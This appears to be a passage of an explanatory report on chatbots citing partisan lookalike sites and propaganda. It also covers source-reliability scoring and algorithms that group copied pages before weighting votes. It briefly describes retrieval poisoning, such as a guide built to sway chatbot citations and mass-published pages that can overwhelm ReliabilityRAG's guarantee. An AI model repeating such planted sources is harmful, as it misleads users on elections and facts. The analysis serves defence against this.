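NewsGuard's journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows these scores beside rated sources in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, for example, the extension showed a score of 15 and the standards TASS had violated.

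The scores don't affect which pages the assistant retrieves or what it writes. A subscriber sees the same answer as everyone else, with a warning beside one of the links, and still has to work out which sentences depend on that source. The extension is most useful to readers who would otherwise assume that ChatGPT has vetted its sources.

Coverage is a larger limitation. The extension covers more than 13,000 sites, and the data that NewsGuard sells to companies covers more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of engagement. That data probably covers a smaller share of AI citations, because AI Overviews and Gemini often cite less popular sites, as Grossman and colleagues found. Journalists can't review such sites as fast as people can create them, and many aren't news sites, so a reader can infer very little from a missing score.

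A single score for a site also hides differences between the site's pages. If a newspaper with a high score repeats an invented claim, as several did with the "Brazilian aardvark", readers will see the high score beside the false claim.

Others object that the ratings are biased. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that NewsGuard began licensing its data to AI companies in 2023, and complains that the firm rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. This can happen with any score that adds up separate criteria, because a state newspaper can earn points for naming its owner and labelling its opinion pieces even if it never criticises its government. But choosing the criteria and their weights involves judgement. An AI company that builds one firm's scores into its assistant applies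 that firm's judgement to every user, whereas a subscriber to the extension can ignore a score or look up the reasons for it.

### The audit of 168 election answers

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit that NewsGuard's analysts published in Politico on 25 September 2026. The audit concerned lookalike sites, which have the name and layout of a local newspaper but belong to a political network. For example, the Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported on both sites, is not connected to the Alaska Independent.

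The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites. The counts in the table assume 24 answers per chatbot, which fits the published percentages.

| Chatbot | Answers that cited a lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
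| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

With so few answers, ChatGPT's rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. ChatGPT probably did cite these sites more often than Grok, but the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The prompts also involved these sites, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general.

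Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap may reflect how many articles there were to retrieve rather than a preference for the left, since the progressive networks published much more during the period.

Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. Readers needed to know who owned the site. An AI-text detector wouldn't have helped, because a political group can hire people to write its articles, and the articles can be accurate. A description such as "a site run by One Nation, a Republican-aligned group" would be more informative than a score out of 100, and a reader who distrusts NewsGuard could check it.

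NewsGuard sells a product that addresses the problem it measured, and Politico did not replicate the audit, but other journalists have found something similar. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. Good guides existed and Claude had already found them, so this wasn't a data void. Giving the established guides extra weight might have kept them in its answers.

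Results on foreign propaganda are more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to chatbots and the largest search engines (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). NPR concluded the chatbots did surprisingly well. In May, NewsGuard had reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when prompted on controversial news. The wording of the prompts may explain much of the difference, as it probably did in the dispute over the Pravda network.

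### Giving credibility scores to the answering model

An AI company could use reliability ratings before the assistant writes its answer. The simplest way is to add a line to each retrieved page, such as "reliability 15 out of 100", and tell the model to take the rating into account. The model may not do this consistently, especially if an unreliable page answers the question more directly than the others.

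*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes inside the model instead. A language model uses numbers called attention weights to determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. CrAM finds the parts of the model where misinformation most affects the answer, and reduces the attention weights there for words from pages with low credibility scores. On two sets of factual questions with misinformation among the retrieved pages, this improved performance by more than 20%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company can use it on its own model but an outsider can't use it on ChatGPT. It would also suppress a correct page just as effectively if that page had a low score.

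### Estimating reliability from agreement

Nobody has rated most websites, so some methods estimate reliability from the pages themselves. They start by giving every source equal weight and take the most common answer to each of many questions as provisionally correct. A source's reliability is then the share of its answers that match these. The next round gives reliable sources more weight, which may change some provisional answers, and the process repeats until the results stop changing.

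Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025) use this kind of cross-checking in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system retrieves pages from sources that are both relevant and reliable, then takes a weighted vote. It consistently did better than the comparison methods when sources differed in reliability.

Copying can make this method underrate the best source. Suppose four sites copy one another and a university's site disagrees with them on four of ten questions. The four sites win every vote, so each gets an estimated reliability of 100% and the university gets 60%, even if it was right all ten times. In the next round, the university's answers count for less.

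*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement by drawing a graph that connects pages that contradict each other. It then finds the largest set of pages with no contradictions, favoring pages the search engine ranked higher. The researchers prove that this protects the answer as long as an attacker controls only a limited number of the pages. Someone who can publish 50,000 pages in a day may well exceed that limit on a narrow question. Four copies of a false page would also form a larger consistent set than one true page.

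### Counting copies once

The remedy is to find out which pages share an origin before counting votes. A simple algorithm for a question with two competing answers works like this:

1. For each retrieved page, a model extracts the answer that the page gives.
2. The software compares every pair of pages. It connects two pages if one cites the other as its source, or if they share at least 40% of their five-word sequences.
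3. Pages that are connected, directly or through other pages, form a group.
4. Each group gets one vote, with a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. The weight of the vote is $w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$.
5. The software adds up the weights for each answer. If the totals are $S_a$ and $S_b$, the probability of answer $a$ is $\frac{e^{S_a}}{e^{S_a}+e^{S_b}}$.
6. If neither answer reaches a chosen probability, such as 90%, the assistant presents both and explains where each comes from.

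The formula assumes that one of the two answers is right, that both were equally likely at the start, and that the groups are independent.

Suppose someone asks how long ryegrass seed takes to sprout, and the assistant retrieves five pages.

| Page | Answer | Connection to other pages | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a lawn blog | 21 days | None of its own | 60% |
| B, a shopping guide | 21 days | Shares 62% of its word sequences with A | 60% |
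| C, a home improvement site | 21 days | Cites A | 60% |
| D, a question-and-answer site | 21 days | Shares 45% of its word sequences with B | 60% |
| E, a university seed trial | 7 days | None | 80% |

Without grouping, each of the first four pages has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for a total of 1.62. The university has ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The assistant would answer 21 days and assign that answer a probability of 56%, although it rates the university as the most reliable source.

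With grouping, pages A to D form one group. D shares little text with A but is connected to it through B. The group's weight is 0.41 against the university's 1.39, and the probability that the answer is 7 days rises to 73%. This is below 90%, so the assistant should report that a university trial measured 7 days, while four sites that seem to share one source give 21 days.

The method can work even if it misses some connections. If paraphrasing hid two of the links and the four pages formed three groups, the university would still win with 54%, but it would lose if all four pages seemed unrelated. Comparing word sequences can't detect copying when a model rewrites every sentence, and comparing meanings can't distinguish copying from independent agreement.

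Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, rely on the fact that independent sources often agree on a true answer but rarely on the same false one. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). If one always copies the other, they do so 20% of the time, which is 50 times as often. Copying makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely (80% against 64%). To use this difference, the software needs some questions with known answers, which it can look for elsewhere on the same sites.

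Grouping copies of a claim improves accuracy only when the claim is wrong. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, paraphrases of a correct document hardly affected accuracy, so counting them once would have changed little. The closest test of grouping in the earlier simulations is the filter Chen and colleagues used to remove overlapping texts, which maintained or improved accuracy. An assistant could also tell readers how many independent origins a claim has, which would help them even if its answer stayed the same.

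### Small sites and obscure questions

Every weighting system needs a default reliability score for unknown sites. In the algorithm above, a score of 50% gives a weight of zero, so a gardener with thirty years of experience and a new website would have no influence. A default of 60% would give some influence to the gardener, but also to each new domain that a spammer registers, unless the software recognises their common origin. A cautious company would probably choose the lower figure, which favours established outlets because a new site can't improve its score without readers and links that it may never get.

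NewsGuard went further in June 2026 with NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted. NewsGuard promises that the answers will contain no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks. A list of approved sites can't guarantee this, because a reliable newspaper may repeat a false claim before anyone has exposed it. The list should still block most direct citations of such networks, but it also excludes anything that only an unlisted site covers.

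That drawback is greatest for obscure questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information. If they are right, giving a Pravda site less weight leaves the assistant with fewer sources and no better one. The assistant then has to be able to say that it found nothing reliable. Google would have given a better answer about the Brownsville company by saying that the only information came from the company's own website.

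### Sources that block AI crawlers

Weighting can't help a source that the assistant isn't allowed to read. For example, while the New York Times and the BBC blocked Google-Extended, no reliability score could have brought them into Gemini's answers.

Such blocks could become more common through Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced new default settings that were to start on 15 September. On new domains, Cloudflare would block bots that collect training data and "agents" that open a page on a user's behalf from pages with ads, but would still admit search crawlers. However, Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and training, so Cloudflare would have blocked them from every site that refused training.

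Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but fewer than 1% want to stay out of search, so the plan would have removed many sites from Google against their owners' wishes. In *Have it both ways* (2026), Cloudflare instead introduced a setting that refuses training and leaves search open. It uses robots.txt, a file in which a site states what crawlers may do. Google and Apple already honour such refusals, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

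Under the default that did take effect, ad-funded sites disallow AI training unless their owners choose otherwise, as Rijo (2026) reported in August in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. This shouldn't keep a page out of ordinary search, but it could keep it out of Gemini if the site disallows training through Google-Extended, which covers more than training.

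The rule for agents matters more for ChatGPT, because Cloudflare counts ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages while ChatGPT answers someone, as an agent. If a site blocks it, ChatGPT may find a page in an index but be unable to read it. The planned default covers only new domains, and owners can change it. Someone who builds a site to get cited, like the man behind the Ballot Brief, will allow agents. A newspaper that depends on advertising has less reason to, since a reader who gets the answer from ChatGPT may never see the ads.

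Payment could change that. NewsGuard AI says it compensates every publisher whose work it cites, which gives good sources a reason to stay available.
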